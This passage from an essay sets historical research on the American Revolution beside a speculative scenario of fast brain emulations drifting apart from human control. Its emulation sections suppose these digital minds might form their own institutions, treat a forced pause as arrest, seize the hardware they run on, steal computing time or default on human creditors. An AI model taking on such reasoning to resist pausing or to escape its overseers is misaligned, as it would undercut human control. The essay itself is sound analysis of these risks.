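*When Did London Learn of the Boston Massacre?* (2014) gives the figure for the Boston Massacre, in which British soldiers killed five colonists. Ruppert's *A Fast Ship from Salem* (2015) traces the two reports of Lexington and Concord.

Even urgent orders travelled slowly. On 27 January 1775 Lord Dartmouth, the minister responsible for the colonies, wrote to General Thomas Gage in Boston, pressing him to use force against the resistance. The letter was still on its way when Burke spoke. It reached Gage in mid-April, eleven weeks after Dartmouth wrote it, and within days Gage sent troops to destroy the colonists' military stores at Concord.

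After the fighting, Gage sent his report on the *Sukey*, a loaded merchant ship. The Massachusetts Provincial Congress, an assembly the colonists had set up in defiance of him, took sworn statements from 97 people in three days. John Derby left with the statements four days after the *Sukey*, in a small, fast schooner carrying only ballast, and reached London about twelve days before Gage's report. The *London Evening Post* printed the colonists' version, in which the British had fired first, while Dartmouth could say only that he had received no official news.

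The government had to guess what had happened. In an official letter to Gage, printed in *Naval Documents of the American Revolution*, it dismissed Derby's account as propaganda and supposed that the detachment Gage had sent to Concord had probably been involved in some minor affair. According to another letter in the collection, *London, 8 June 1775*, Gage's dispatches had still not arrived by that date. When they did, they confirmed most of Derby's account, though Gage blamed the colonists for the first shot. Dartmouth replied three weeks later and told Gage to send important news by a light naval vessel in future. If his letter crossed as quickly as the *Sukey*, Gage received it in mid-August, nearly four months after the battle.

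Meanwhile the colonists were governing themselves. Burke told the Commons that Virginia's royal governor, Lord Dunmore, had admitted that people obeyed the new committees far better than they ever had the old government. Parliament had abolished the old constitution of Massachusetts, expecting anarchy to frighten the province into submission, but Massachusetts had lived in reasonably good order for almost a year without a governor, a council or judges. Burke worried that sensible people who had seen this would be much less afraid of a struggle with Britain.

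The Olive Branch Petition was the Continental Congress's last appeal to George III for a settlement. It reached London on 14 August, according to *Wartime Proclamations*. The king refused to receive it, and the National Archives' *The Olive Branch Petition* dates his proclamation against the rebels to 23 August. On 1 September, the men who had brought the petition handed it to Dartmouth, who told them there would be no answer, according to the National Park Service's *The Olive Branch Petition*. Congress learned of the refusal in November, four months after signing the petition.

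But the delay did not decide the outcome. George III considered Congress an illegal body and would presumably have refused its petition even if a telegraph had brought it in July. Gage's dispatches had angered him, and he had no intention of negotiating with subjects in rebellion. With instant messages, the colonists might have given up on him sooner. The slow post did give their new institutions time to become established, and by November Congress had been running an army for nearly five months.

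### Was the ocean to blame?

The Atlantic was as wide in 1675 as in 1775, so its width cannot explain why the break came when it did. Measured in time, the distance had also been shrinking. The historian Ian Steele argued in *The English Atlantic* (1986), which covers the years 1675 to 1740, that the ocean was more a highway than a barrier, and that more ships, new postal services and newspapers were drawing the empire together. In an article, *Time, Communications and Society* (1974), he noted that mail ships from England to Barbados took an average of 35 days between 1702 and 1711, covering over 120 miles a day. Four decades later, England's fastest overnight coach covered 55.5 miles a day.

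News sped up too. The blog post *In the 1720s, news datelined London appeared in colonial newspapers on average* (2015) quotes figures from the historian Thomas Slaughter. London news was on average 162 days old when colonial newspapers printed it in the 1710s, and 83 days old by about 1740 (the passage says 1730, which looks like a slip from the context). If delay had been the main cause of disloyalty, the colonists should have grown more loyal as news sped up. They apparently did until the 1760s, but then they rebelled even though the mail was faster than it had been for their grandparents.

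Better communication may even have contributed to the quarrel. Herman (2025) argues in *The Imperial Public Sphere* that newspapers gave people in the colonies and Ireland a clearer idea of their place in the empire and a way to object to it. Colonial printers at first imitated London papers, but by the 1760s they were publishing petitions, reporting protests and disputing Parliament's policies. This fits Breen's account of colonists who felt insulted because they followed English opinion so closely. Dublin was much closer to London than Boston was, and its newspapers carried the same kind of protest.

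Some delays and silences that looked like effects of distance were also due to neglect. Gage could have sent a faster ship. In 1700 the governor in Boston, Lord Bellomont, complained that three ships had arrived from London without one letter from the king's ministers. He asked what people there could think, except that the king did not care about his colonies or that their governor was in disgrace (quoted in Steele's notes).

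Australia is the strongest evidence that distance alone was not enough to cause a break. Putnis (2010), in *News, Time and Imagined Community in Colonial Australia*, describes how slowly news travelled there. The first British settlers, most of them convicts, left Portsmouth in May 1787 and sailed for over eight months. They received no letters until June 1790, when a ship brought word that the king had gone mad and recovered and that there had been a revolution in France. In 1805 two captured Spanish ships arrived in Sydney, and the governor had to hold them because he did not know whether Britain was at war with Spain. The two countries had been at war since January, but Sydney received no official report until April 1806.

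The first regular mail ships from Britain to Australia, in 1844, took between 113 and 134 days. By the late 1860s the mail took about 50. A telegraph line connected Australia to Europe in 1872, and in 1877 a message from London took most of a day to reach Melbourne. New Zealand was farther away. Sailing ships from Britain commonly took three months or more to get there, and the first cable to New Zealand, laid from Australia, opened in 1876.

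Neither country revolted against Britain. Early New South Wales was a prison colony with a garrison, so the lack of a revolt there is weak evidence, but the free settlers of the 1850s were enthusiastic about the empire even though late news from Britain could badly mislead them. In December 1854 a ship brought Sydney a false report that the Russian fortress of Sebastopol had fallen to Britain and its allies. London had believed the story for three days, but Sydney's newspapers celebrated it for three weeks because the correction was still at sea. Australians gave more than £140,000 to the widows and orphans of British soldiers in the Crimean War, and Putnis cites the historian Ken Inglis's view that opponents of the war were more isolated in Sydney than they would have been in England.

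By the later 1850s, London was leaving the Australian and New Zealand settlers to run most of their own affairs, unlike the Americans before their break, so there were fewer orders for distance to delay. Burke also attributed the American crisis to more than distance. He said that a spirit of liberty had grown up in the colonies and then clashed with an exercise of power that was incompatible with it. Distance seems to have made close control impractical and local government necessary, which mattered a great deal once Parliament insisted on close control.

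### How long would an emulation wait?

The length of the wait follows directly from the speed-up:

*subjective delay = speed-up × calendar delay*

| Calendar delay | Fast case (speed-up of 1,000) | Slow case (speed-up of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 17 hours | 5 minutes |
| One hour | 42 days | 5 hours |
| A night's sleep (8 hours) | 11 months | 40 hours |
| A weekend (48 hours) | 5½ years | 10 days |
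| Three months to pass a law | 250 years | 15 months |

In the fast case, a human who answers a message after an hour has kept the emulation waiting about 42 days, roughly as long as an Atlantic crossing took. A human government would have to reply within three hours to match the four months that Congress waited for news of its petition. If humans sent nothing over a weekend, the emulations would wait longer for news than the first settlers in Sydney did. The emulations would live through a period as long as the whole colonial era in about two months, and whatever risk each subjective generation carries would build up at the same pace.

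Delay would then have all the effects it had in 1775. By the time a human instruction reached the emulations, their situation would have changed. A human official who spent an hour reading a report would finish with information six weeks out of date. Emulations would also need their own courts and managers, because two of them in a contract dispute could hardly wait years while a human judge sat for one day. They could build these institutions just to handle ordinary business, without any disloyal intention. But, as Burke said of the American committees, people who find they can govern themselves are less afraid of a quarrel.

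The wait for replies might also bother emulations more than it bothered colonists. Steele wrote that people can share a society only if they have "a network of communications judged adequate by the people using it". An eighteenth-century merchant had never known anything faster than a ship, but an emulation would remember friends replying in seconds, so a six-week delay would probably feel like being ignored.

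This kind of distance is almost entirely a problem for the fast case. In the slow case, five subjective hours is an ordinary wait for an email, and a reply the next morning would feel as if it had come two days later. A subjective period as long as the colonial period would take more than three decades of human time, long enough for humans to notice a change in attitude and respond to it. An operator paying tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run an emulation would also have good reason to answer its messages.

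### Where speed differs from an ocean

An ocean delays both sides equally. Dartmouth and Gage each had to wait for the other's reply, and both thought at the same speed. Between humans and fast emulations, only the emulations would wait long. An emulation could spend a subjective week on a human's question and still answer in ten minutes. Humans could therefore have very recent news of what emulations were doing, which the British government never had of Massachusetts, but they would struggle to read it all, since each day would bring almost three years of events. They would also be negotiating with people who had weeks to prepare between remarks, an advantage that no colonist had over Parliament.

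Speed can also change, unlike the width of the Atlantic. An operator could slow emulations down, or pause them while humans considered a decision. A paused emulation has a speed-up of zero, so by the formula it would experience no wait. But a country that slowed its emulations would fall behind one that did not, and an emulation that thought of itself as a citizen might regard a forced pause as a kind of arrest.

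If the market set emulation speeds, the gap between emulations and humans would probably start small and grow. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that the first emulations would work mostly with humans, using processes designed for human speeds, so running much faster might not be worth the price of the hardware. As emulations came to do more of the work, groups of them that agreed on a faster speed would gain more from it. The opposite happened in the Atlantic, where the delay between the colonies and the homeland shrank during the century before they separated. Early habits of cooperation between humans and emulations might not last as emulations sped up.

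Some emulations could run at human speed and act as go-betweens. After an hour of talks with humans, such an emulation would be six subjective weeks behind its fast colleagues, but it could switch to their speed and spend a week catching up in ten calendar minutes. Colonial agents in London did similar work without that advantage. Derby's papers were meant for one of these agents, Benjamin Franklin, who had lived in London for most of the previous eighteen years. But Franklin had recently sailed for Philadelphia, where he signed the Declaration of Independence the next year. Go-betweens can explain each side to the other, but they may not keep the two together.

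Finally, unlike Britain and its colonies, humans and emulations would stay within reach of each other. In 1775, Britain had to ship an army across 3,000 miles of ocean to enforce its laws. An emulation's hardware would sit in a building on Earth that needed electricity and cooling, and human police might be an hour's drive away. In the fast case, the emulations inside would have 42 subjective days to prepare if they saw the police set out, but little protection if someone cut the power without warning. Nearness makes human authority easier to enforce than Britain's was, and also makes it harder for either side to let the other go and stop worrying about it.

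### Would fast emulations be separated from each other?

Hanson wrote in his 1994 essay that, to fast uploads, communication delays "would make the Earth feel bigger". This implies some separation among the emulations. A signal in optical fibre needs at least 170 milliseconds to travel from London to Sydney and back. At a speed-up of 1,000, that is nearly three subjective minutes, which is too long for a conversation but fine for letters. The delay across a city twenty kilometres wide would be about a fifth of a subjective second, which helps to explain why Hanson's emulations live packed together in a few cities. Even a signal's round trip between Mars and Earth would take between about four subjective days and a month, less time than Congress waited for an answer from London.

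Moving an emulation might take longer. Hanson expected emulations to travel as data over ordinary communication lines. If an emulation's state filled one petabyte, a line carrying a trillion bits a second would need more than two hours to send it. Friends running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as a wait of about three months, roughly the length of a voyage to Australia by sailing ship.

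Differences in speed would divide emulations more than geography would. If a retired emulation running at 10 times human speed took one subjective hour to answer a letter, a worker running at 1,000 times human speed would wait about four subjective days for the reply. Like a human, the retired emulation would find the workers' world too fast to follow, and it might also depend on savings that the workers could refuse to honour. Hanson told MIT IDE that both humans and retired emulations would care greatly about what came after the emulation era. If emulations did break from humanity, the slower ones might side with the humans.

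## Did economic interests pull the two sides apart?

In Hanson's scenario, biological humans and retired emulations would both live largely on money that faster emulations owed them. Britain and its colonies also had financial ties. Parliament's trade laws decided where colonists could sell their most valuable crops, and British merchants supplied much of the colonists' credit. If the colonists lost enough money under these arrangements, those losses could explain the break even if the two cultures had not drifted apart.

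### How the Navigation Acts worked

The Navigation Acts, which Parliament passed from 1651 onwards, reserved most of the empire's trade for its own subjects. Only ships from within the empire could carry goods to or from the colonies, and at least three-quarters of each crew had to be British, according to Alexander Hamilton Society's *1776*. Colonists counted as British for this purpose. The Acts also listed, or "enumerated", certain exports that colonists generally had to send to Britain even if the final buyer was Dutch or German. The important ones on the mainland were tobacco, rice, indigo and naval stores such as tar. Wheat was never on the list, according to Our American Revolution's *The Navigation Acts*. An act of 1663 also made most European goods bound for the colonies pass through an English port first, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Navigation Acts*.

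The colonists got substantial benefits in return. Parliament banned tobacco growing in Britain, which gave colonial planters that market to themselves, and it charged lower duties on many colonial goods than on foreign ones. It also paid subsidies of about £47,000 a year for indigo, naval stores and lumber. New England's shipbuilders gained from the exclusion of foreign ships. The Royal Navy protected colonial vessels, and Britain paid North African states not to seize them. Enforcement was also weak. Colonial courts rarely upheld convictions under the trade laws, according to *Primary Sources*, a collection of documents on the Acts.

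Tobacco growers had the most obvious complaint. When a Virginia planter in 1770 sold a hogshead of tobacco, a barrel holding about 1,000 pounds, it had to go to Britain first even if it would be smoked in Amsterdam. A merchant in Britain unloaded it, paid port fees and import duty, reclaimed most of the duty, took a commission and loaded it onto another ship for Holland. Buyers in Amsterdam could get tobacco elsewhere, so the planter bore much of the extra cost by accepting a lower price.

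The economic historian Robert Paul Thomas estimated how much colonial tobacco growers lost by having to ship through Britain. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of the Effects of British Imperial Policy*, Thomas (1965) used the gap between Amsterdam and Philadelphia tobacco prices after independence, when Americans could ship directly, to work out what growers would have received before independence if they could have done the same. He concluded that their price in 1770 would have been 49 per cent higher. His totals imply that planters received about £6 14s. per hogshead and would otherwise have received about £10. The method assumes that nothing else changed the gap between the two prices, which is a strong assumption given the eight-year war in between. But the detour was certainly common, since about 85 per cent of the enumerated goods that colonists sent to Britain in 1770 went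 on to northern Europe.

### How large was the burden?

In 1939, the historian Lawrence Harper made the first serious estimate. After subtracting the bounties, he put the yearly cost of the rules on tobacco, rice and European imports at between $2.56 million and $7.04 million, and called it a heavy burden.

Thomas asked how the colonies would have fared from 1763 if they had been independent but still traded in a world of rival empires. He started in 1763 because he thought the only alternative to British rule before then was French or Spanish rule. He expected to find a small burden, so whenever he had to guess, he tried to overstate the costs and understate the benefits. His results for 1770 were as follows.

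| Effect of belonging to the empire, 1770 | Gain or loss to the colonies |
|---|---|
| Lower prices and lost sales: tobacco | −£326,000 |
| Lower prices and lost sales: rice | −£120,000 |
| Lower prices and lost sales: other enumerated goods | −£53,000 |
| Dearer imports | −£121,000 |
| Lower British duties on colonial goods | +£55,000 |
| Bounties | +£33,000 |
| Protection by the army | +£145,000 |
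| Protection by the navy | +£206,000 |
| **Net effect** | **−£181,000** |

The net loss comes to 42 cents a person, and Thomas guessed that average income was about $100 a year. He reckoned that even if the true loss was double his estimate, it would have been only about 1 per cent of income.

Some of the entries are uncertain. The rice figure depends on a single colonial price, from 1760. Thomas valued the navy's protection by assuming that cargo insurance would have cost twice as much without it, and the army's by the cost of the 5,000 soldiers that the United States later needed. Many colonists doubted that the British troops were there to protect them. If the army's protection is left out, the loss rises to about 76 cents a person, still less than 1 per cent of income.

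Thomas and Harper disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Before counting military protection, Thomas estimated the burden at $2.66 million, close to the bottom of Harper's range. The main difference was that Thomas then subtracted what the colonists would have had to spend on their own defense. Harper's higher figures also came partly from a method that Thomas said measured the wrong quantity.

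*The Navigation Acts Revisited* (1992), by the economist Larry Sawers, concluded that the Acts had imposed substantial burdens, according to a bibliography by the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies. Lecture slides by the economist Parman (2018) summarise Sawers's argument. He thought Thomas had made the wrong comparison, because people deciding on independence would have cared more about the following decades than about 1770. Colonial manufacturing was growing, so rules that favoured British manufacturers would have cost more each year, while protection from France was worth less. Sawers also thought an average per person was the wrong measure, since the leaders of the Revolution had more to gain than most colonists.

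Most specialists still agree with Thomas about the total cost. Marginal Revolution's *How bad were the Navigation Acts really?* (2013) quotes a survey in which nearly 90 per cent of economists and historians agreed that the Acts' trade restrictions had cost the colonists little.

But some people can lose a lot even when the total loss is small. On the figures above, a planter who sent fifty hogsheads a year to the Continent lost about £165 (roughly $820), eight times an average person's income. Thomas accepted this point after another economist, Roger Ransom, showed that most of the burden fell on the South. In his reply, *British Imperial Policy and the Economic Interpretation of the American Revolution*, Thomas (1968) argued that losses concentrated on a few groups could have produced a "passionate minority" with good reason to resist, while most people neither gained nor lost enough to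 take risks. He proposed testing this by sampling the groups that Parliament's laws had helped or harmed. If the losers had mostly become rebels and the gainers Loyalists, the economic explanation would hold, and if not, historians should look for a different one.

### Debt and paper money

Large planters were also among those who owed the most to Britain. A planter typically sent his crop to a merchant in London, who sold it, bought the clothes and furniture the planter had ordered, and lent him the difference when the crop did not cover the bill. Smaller planters borrowed from larger ones. Thomas Jefferson, who had inherited such debts himself, wrote in 1786 that the debts passed from father to son until planters became "a species of property" attached to London merchant houses. According to *Navigation Acts, Economic Burden on the American Colonies*, the historian Charles Beard thought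 these debts were one of the powerful causes of the Revolution.

Debtors and creditors also quarrelled over money. The colonies bought more from Britain than they sold there and paid the difference in coin, so colonial governments printed paper money to replace it. Some of it lost value quickly. In 1720 about £219 in Massachusetts paper bought £100 sterling, but by 1749 it took £1,033, according to exchange rates in Parman's slides. A British merchant who had to accept that paper in 1749 for a debt from 1720 would have lost nearly four-fifths of what the colonist owed him.

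Parliament responded by restricting paper money in New England in 1751. The Currency Act of 1764 then forbade the other colonies to issue new paper money as legal tender, which creditors must accept. This protected British lenders, but it left colonists short of cash during the slump that followed the Seven Years' War. Some colonies had managed their money carefully and avoided a collapse like the one in Massachusetts, and their colonists resented being restricted because of other colonies' mistakes.

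*An economic interpretation of the American Revolution* (Egnal and Ernst, 2012; first published in 1972) is the fullest attempt to build these grievances into a theory. They argue that the Atlantic economy changed deeply in the half century before independence, and that English capital and decisions increasingly dominated the colonies. From the 1740s, British firms sent over more goods on easier credit and sold many of them at auction or directly to shopkeepers, undercutting the established importers of Boston, New York and Philadelphia. In Virginia and Maryland, Scottish firms opened stores and bought tobacco from small growers, taking business that had once gone through the great planters. When credit tightened, as it did after a banking crash in 1772, British lenders called in debts across the colonies.

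Breen thought the same influx of goods had made colonists feel more British. Both effects are possible, since a Boston importer could admire English china and still hate the firm selling it for less down the street. Egnal and Ernst argue that merchants used the boycotts of British goods in the 1760s partly to clear unsold stock, and that wealthy colonists ultimately wanted control over their own economy. Economic accounts of the break still have defenders. The Wilson Quarterly (2012) describes an article by Staughton Lynd and David Waldstreicher that calls the reasons for independence "fundamentally economic".

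### What interests leave unexplained

The economist Deirdre McCloskey argues in her 2025 essay *Economic Causes and Consequences of the American Revolution* that the Navigation Acts can't explain the rebellion by themselves, because by the 1770s they had been in force for over a century. She agrees that the Virginians who lost most from the tobacco rules were among the most active rebels, but traces the Revolution to liberal ideas that had been growing in the colonies for generations. She also points out that Canadians lived under the same Parliament and stayed in the empire.

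Egnal and Ernst explain the timing better, because the spread of British credit and the slumps of the 1760s and 1770s were recent. Their theory explains less well who rebelled. Massachusetts led the resistance although it grew almost no tobacco or rice and its shipping prospered inside the empire. South Carolina's planters joined a rebellion that would end the bounty on their indigo, and Thomas notes that the crop disappeared after independence. Jamaica's sugar planters remained loyal despite deep debts to London, though they also had a protected British market to lose.

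The leaders' occupations do not settle the matter either. Parman reproduces figures for the founders of 1776 and 1787 in which 37 per cent of those from New England were merchants and 30 per cent of those from the South were farmers or planters, but lawyers were the largest group in both regions. Some of those lawyers also owned plantations or worked for merchants, so the figures are still compatible with Sawers's view.

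Material interests probably gave some influential people a reason to quarrel with Britain and to fund the quarrel. But those interests seem to have been too weak, and too loosely tied to which side people took, to have caused the break alone. The Massachusetts case suggests that colonists cared about who had the right to make economic decisions, even when those decisions cost them little.

### What humans and emulations would want from each other

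Emulations would have more at stake than the colonists did, because they would need someone's hardware and electricity to exist, while a Virginian who quarrelled with his London merchant could still grow his own food.

Hanson's 1994 essay gives the most detailed account of how the economic interests of humans and emulations might fit together. A new copy needs a computer to run on and perhaps a robot body. If it has no money, a lender can pay for these and collect repayments from its wages. The copy is worth making, from the point of view of the emulation that agrees to it, as long as

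*wage ≥ hardware and electricity + loan repayment + the least it would be willing to live on*

Hanson argues that emulations, like the contract lawyers in his example, would be copied until their wages fell to the cost of making and running another copy. Human wages would fall too, but total wealth would rise, and most humans could stop working and still grow richer if they had spread their savings widely enough.

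Humans who live on rent and interest would want high returns from hardware, electricity and loans, while emulations would want all three to be cheap. A small loss would matter much more to emulations than it did to the colonists. Free colonists were prosperous by the standards of the time and could lose 1 per cent of their income without much hardship. An emulation whose wage only just covered its costs might have to run more slowly or stop if its rent rose by 1 per cent and its wage did not. Hanson expects most emulations to be people who value life even when it is hard. That might make them less resentful, but they would still have to cover the higher rent.

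Ownership of copies could cause even more bitter disputes, which the colonies never had because colonists could not be copied. A firm that had paid to train an emulation would want to recover the cost by selling many copies, as software companies do. The emulation might want fewer copies, since each one would compete with it for work, or it might want a share of the price. Hanson thinks some families of copies would centralise decisions about copying to keep their wages up. He also warns that a single stolen copy could become millions of illicit ones, tortured into working as slaves.

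Humans would also have conflicting interests among themselves. In a published debate (Hanson and Hughes 2006), the bioethicist James Hughes objected that most people have little reason to expect a share of the new wealth, and called for redistribution and for rules to slow the change. Total wealth could rise while people who had only their labour to sell were ruined, just as tobacco planters suffered losses that Thomas's average does not show. Hanson replied that it was unclear who the poor would be, since emulations would have far less income per head than humans. A tax on emulations to support humans would therefore take from the poorer group. He also argued that the only way to keep emulation wages far above the cost of making a copy would be to prevent most copies from existing.

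Hughes is right that Hanson's optimism depends on who owns the capital when emulations arrive. Hanson's remedy is for people to diversify their savings, which doesn't help those who have none. If many humans ended up poor, they would probably vote for heavy taxes on emulations, which Hanson thought could provoke a revolt.

In the slow case, almost none of this market would exist. At $40,000 an hour, running one emulation at human speed costs about $350 million a year. Hardly anyone earns that much, so nobody would lend against an emulation's wages. Emulations would depend on a government, a company or a rich patron, and the conflict would be over whether the patron could cut the budget, change the terms or switch them off. A few thousand dependants would have little economic power to resist, though they would have good reason to look for a cheaper computer and a second patron.

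All these arrangements also assume that owners can keep control of their machines. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if property rights in computing time are essentially enforceable, and is more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. Much therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. An emulation that could break into other people's machines would not need to pay rent or borrow money, and could copy itself on its victims' hardware. Hackers could also steal emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that sharing the technology openly would make it safer if computers can be kept secure, and possibly more dangerous if they cannot.

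Smuggling had a milder effect on the British Empire. Colonists put up with the Navigation Acts for a century partly because they could evade them, and they came to hate the British customs officers who enforced the rules more strictly after 1763. Theft of computing time would be much more serious, because it would take away the property that humans were living off. Secure computers would stop a thief, but emulations that ran the courts and the banks could still cancel debts by passing a law.

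### A planter's debt and an emulation's debt

During the American Revolutionary War, Virginia allowed its citizens to settle debts to British creditors by paying depreciated paper money into the state's loan office. The peace treaty of 1783 barred legal obstacles to collecting debts, but state courts and legislatures obstructed British creditors for years. British merchants eventually claimed nearly £5 million, including interest, and the United States settled the claims for £600,000 in 1802.

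An emulation's debt would resemble a planter's. Each borrows from people in another society, who then have a claim on the borrower's future work, and each might see breaking with that society as a way out. The debts could also last for generations. If interest rates kept up with growth in the fast case, an unpaid debt would double every month. At a speed-up of 1,000, a month is about 83 subjective years, so the emulation would experience the rate as less than 1 per cent a year, far below what planters paid. But a human's loan for one calendar year would last a thousand subjective years. Successive copies would work to repay it, with less and less sense of what the lender had done for them.

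An emulation in debt could, however, be much more vulnerable to its creditor than a planter was. A planter owned land and enslaved people, and could live comfortably while ignoring letters from London. An emulation's creditor might own the computer it ran on, and could turn it off after a missed payment. This makes an individual default less likely, but it gives emulations as a group a stronger reason to take control of the hardware. A new copy would also remember agreeing to its loan a moment earlier, whereas Jefferson's heirs never agreed to his father-in-law's debts. The copy might therefore feel the debt was fair at first, though it is harder to say how it would feel a subjective century later.

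The Americans had a reason to settle with their British creditors because they wanted to keep trading with Britain, and British merchants were soon lending to them again. Hanson hopes lenders could put the same pressure on emulations by refusing any whose copies had deliberately defaulted, or by lending to a whole family of copies at once. This would work as long as emulations needed new loans from humans. Once they held most of the capital, they could borrow from one another, and would only have to worry about whether other emulations would trust them less for cheating humans.

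London merchants who lost money in Virginia could trade elsewhere, and most people in Britain had never lent money to a planter. In Hanson's scenario, by contrast, nearly every human would be a creditor of the emulations and would have no wages to fall back on.

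## Did self-government cause the break or prevent it?

Virginia could keep British creditors waiting for years because Virginians sat in its legislature and on its courts. They had held much of that power long before independence. By 1763 each of the thirteen colonies had an elected assembly, and the assemblies had taken control of most public money over decades in which London seldom interfered. This self-government may have helped cause the break, but Britain later gave its settlers in Canada, Australia and New Zealand far more of it, and those countries became independent without a war.

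### How the assemblies gained control of money

In most colonies the king appointed the governor, who could veto laws, dissolve the assembly and command the militia. But a governor could not raise taxes unless the assembly agreed, and in many colonies the assembly also voted his salary.

London told its governors in Massachusetts to obtain a permanent salary, but the assembly kept refusing. William Pencak's essay *Warfare and Political Change in Massachusetts* gives some of the votes. Governor William Burnet's best result in the 1720s was a 54 to 18 defeat on a weaker proposal to guarantee only one governor's pay. In 1732 the assembly voted 56 to 1 to leave the treasury empty unless it could decide what each sum was for. It gave way a year later, after the king threatened his displeasure, but by then Governor Jonathan Belcher was putting much of his effort into persuading London to drop the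 salary demand. Assemblies in North Carolina, New Jersey and Pennsylvania also refused permanent salaries, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Rise of Colonial Assemblies*.

Historians once overstated the importance of the quarrels over governors' salaries. The encyclopedia entry *The Rise of the Assembly* points out that assemblies rarely withheld a salary altogether and that many governors had other sources of income. Virginia's governor, for example, drew his salary from a permanent duty on tobacco exports. The assemblies gained more power from their general control of taxes and spending. An assembly that voted money for a fort or a court could also name the people who would spend it, so assemblies came to manage much of what governors were supposed to run. In Virginia, the speaker of the assembly was also the colony's treasurer until 1766.

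War strengthened the assemblies further, because Britain needed men and supplies from them and they could ask for privileges in return. Benning Wentworth, the governor of New Hampshire, wrote during the Seven Years' War that his assembly's encroachments had made his commission and instructions practically useless. Thomas Pownall of Massachusetts could not find one case on the continent of a governor carrying out royal instructions that the people disputed.

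The historian Jack P. Greene used this kind of evidence to build a general account of the empire in *Peripheries and Center* (1986), whose title refers to the colonies and London. His *The Constitutional Origins of the American Revolution* (2011) sums up the argument that the empire worked by consent, with London and the colonies negotiating over who had authority. Effective power in each colony was local. The empire had no written constitution, so the best guide to its rules was custom. Greene thinks the Revolution resulted mainly from a dispute about those rules, in which both sides had a legitimate case.

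### Rights to defend, and people able to defend them

English lawyers had long held that established custom could become law. Colonists could therefore regard the powers their assemblies had won as rights, even if a governor had first conceded them because he needed money. Officials in London saw the same powers as abuses that Britain had been too busy to correct.

Britain began trying to tighten its control over the colonies before the Seven Years' War. Greene (1977), in *'A Posture of Hostility'*, dates the change to the years 1748 to 1756, when the Board of Trade, which advised the government on the colonies, abandoned conciliation and tried to impose strict control, but largely failed. From 1759 London tried harder, rejecting more colonial laws and insisting that unusual ones contain a suspending clause, which stopped a law from taking effect until London had approved it. One official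 aim was to weaken the colonial assemblies, described at the time as "Clipping the Wings of the Assemblies".

The assemblies also gave many colonists practice in governing. In Massachusetts between 1713 and 1740, only 27 of the 104 represented towns had a member who sat on fifteen or more committees in a year. Between 1740 and 1764, when the assembly spent much of its time organising war, 86 of 123 did. Pencak describes men who negotiated with other colonies and kept accounts, muster rolls and supply shipments in order. Their sons and successors needed the same skills to run a rebellion.

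In 1774 the colonists used their assemblies to organize resistance. Virginia's governor dissolved the assembly in May, and many of its members met at a nearby tavern, agreed on a boycott and called a convention, which chose Virginia's delegates to the Continental Congress. In late September General Gage cancelled a meeting of the Massachusetts assembly due to open on 5 October. About ninety members met anyway and formed the Provincial Congress, which soon told towns to send their taxes to its own treasurer instead of the king's. Without an assembly, a protest movement would have had to find leaders whom strangers would obey and persuade people to pay them.

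Yet the same institutions had served Britain well a few years earlier. Greene's essay *The Seven Years' War and the American Revolution*, in the same volume as Pencak's, cites an estimate that the colonies raised about twenty thousand soldiers a year and paid about half the cost themselves. The assemblies made resistance possible, but they had no settled intention of leaving the empire. Rakove (2026) writes in *The Invention of American Constitutionalism* that until fighting began in April 1775, colonial leaders mainly wanted to restore the arrangements from before the Seven Years' War.

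### Parliament's claim and the colonists' answer

On 18 March 1766, the day it repealed the Stamp Act, Parliament passed the Declaratory Act. *The Declaratory Act* (Teaching American History) calls the colonies subordinate to the crown and Parliament, and claims that the two together had full power to make laws binding the colonies "in all cases whatsoever". It also voided any colonial resolution that denied this power. Parliament had used similar language about Ireland in 1719.

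Parliament's claim to authority over the colonies rested on a theory of sovereignty. Since the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, which made Parliament supreme over the king, most British politicians had believed that every state must have one final authority and that in Britain it was the king acting with Parliament. By this reasoning, if the colonies belonged to the British state, Parliament could legislate for them on every subject. Any limit on that power would make them, to that extent, a foreign country.

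Colonists answered that authority in the empire was already divided. Parliament regulated trade across the ocean, and each assembly taxed its own people and made internal laws. By 1774, according to *Why Was the American Revolution a War?* (Lake 2025), almost all of them regarded their assemblies as equal to Parliament under a common king. They expected the king to protect their rights against Parliament, although in Britain he could no longer govern in opposition to it.

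An exchange in Massachusetts shows how the British theory could backfire. In January 1773 Governor Thomas Hutchinson told the assembly that he knew of no line between Parliament's supreme authority and the total independence of the colonies. He meant this as a warning, since he assumed nobody wanted independence. The assembly replied that if there was no line, the colonies were either Parliament's vassals or independent of it, and that the colonies' founders could not have meant them to be vassals.

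Greene thinks the colonists' reading of the constitution was at least as good as Parliament's. Hutson (1991), reviewing Greene's *Peripheries and Center*, objects that the book puts too much weight on custom. The First Continental Congress and many revolutionary writers also appealed to natural law, meaning rights that people have whatever their government's customs. The objection matters for emulations because they could claim natural rights as soon as they began running, while a claim from custom takes time to build up.

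Divided sovereignty was workable, whichever side had the better legal case. Lake notes that the empire had operated under it for more than a century and that the United States later put it into a written constitution. So legal theory alone does not explain why nobody found a compromise.

### Galloway's plan for a shared legislature

Joseph Galloway, the speaker of Pennsylvania's assembly, offered the First Continental Congress a compromise on 28 September 1774. The colonial assemblies would elect a Grand Council every three years, and the king would appoint a president-general who could veto its acts. Each colony would keep control of its internal affairs. On matters that concerned both Britain and the colonies, or more than one colony, either Parliament or the council could propose a law, but both had to approve it. In wartime the council could grant the king money without Parliament's approval.

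The plan would have given the colonies a veto over new taxes from London. It would also have made the council formally an inferior branch of the British legislature, which many delegates disliked. Patrick Henry of Virginia argued that the plan would free Americans from a corrupt House of Commons only to put them under an American legislature that Britain could bribe. The delegates voted six colonies to five to put off discussing it and later removed it from their minutes. In October they declared instead that only the colonial assemblies could legislate on taxation and internal affairs, subject to the king's veto, though they would accept honest regulation of trade.

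The plan failed by one colony, but Parliament would also have had to accept it, and that winter it rejected milder proposals from its own members. Even if Parliament had accepted the plan, it could have repealed it later. This problem is central to Lake's account of the war. No Parliament could bind the next one, so colonists had no reason to trust a promise of restraint. Seats in Parliament might have helped, but they were politically unacceptable in Britain. The British government had no reason to trust the colonies either. An assembly might agree to limit smuggling or western settlement, but it had little means of enforcing the limits, and its voters would not have wanted it to try.

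### How a disagreement can stay hidden

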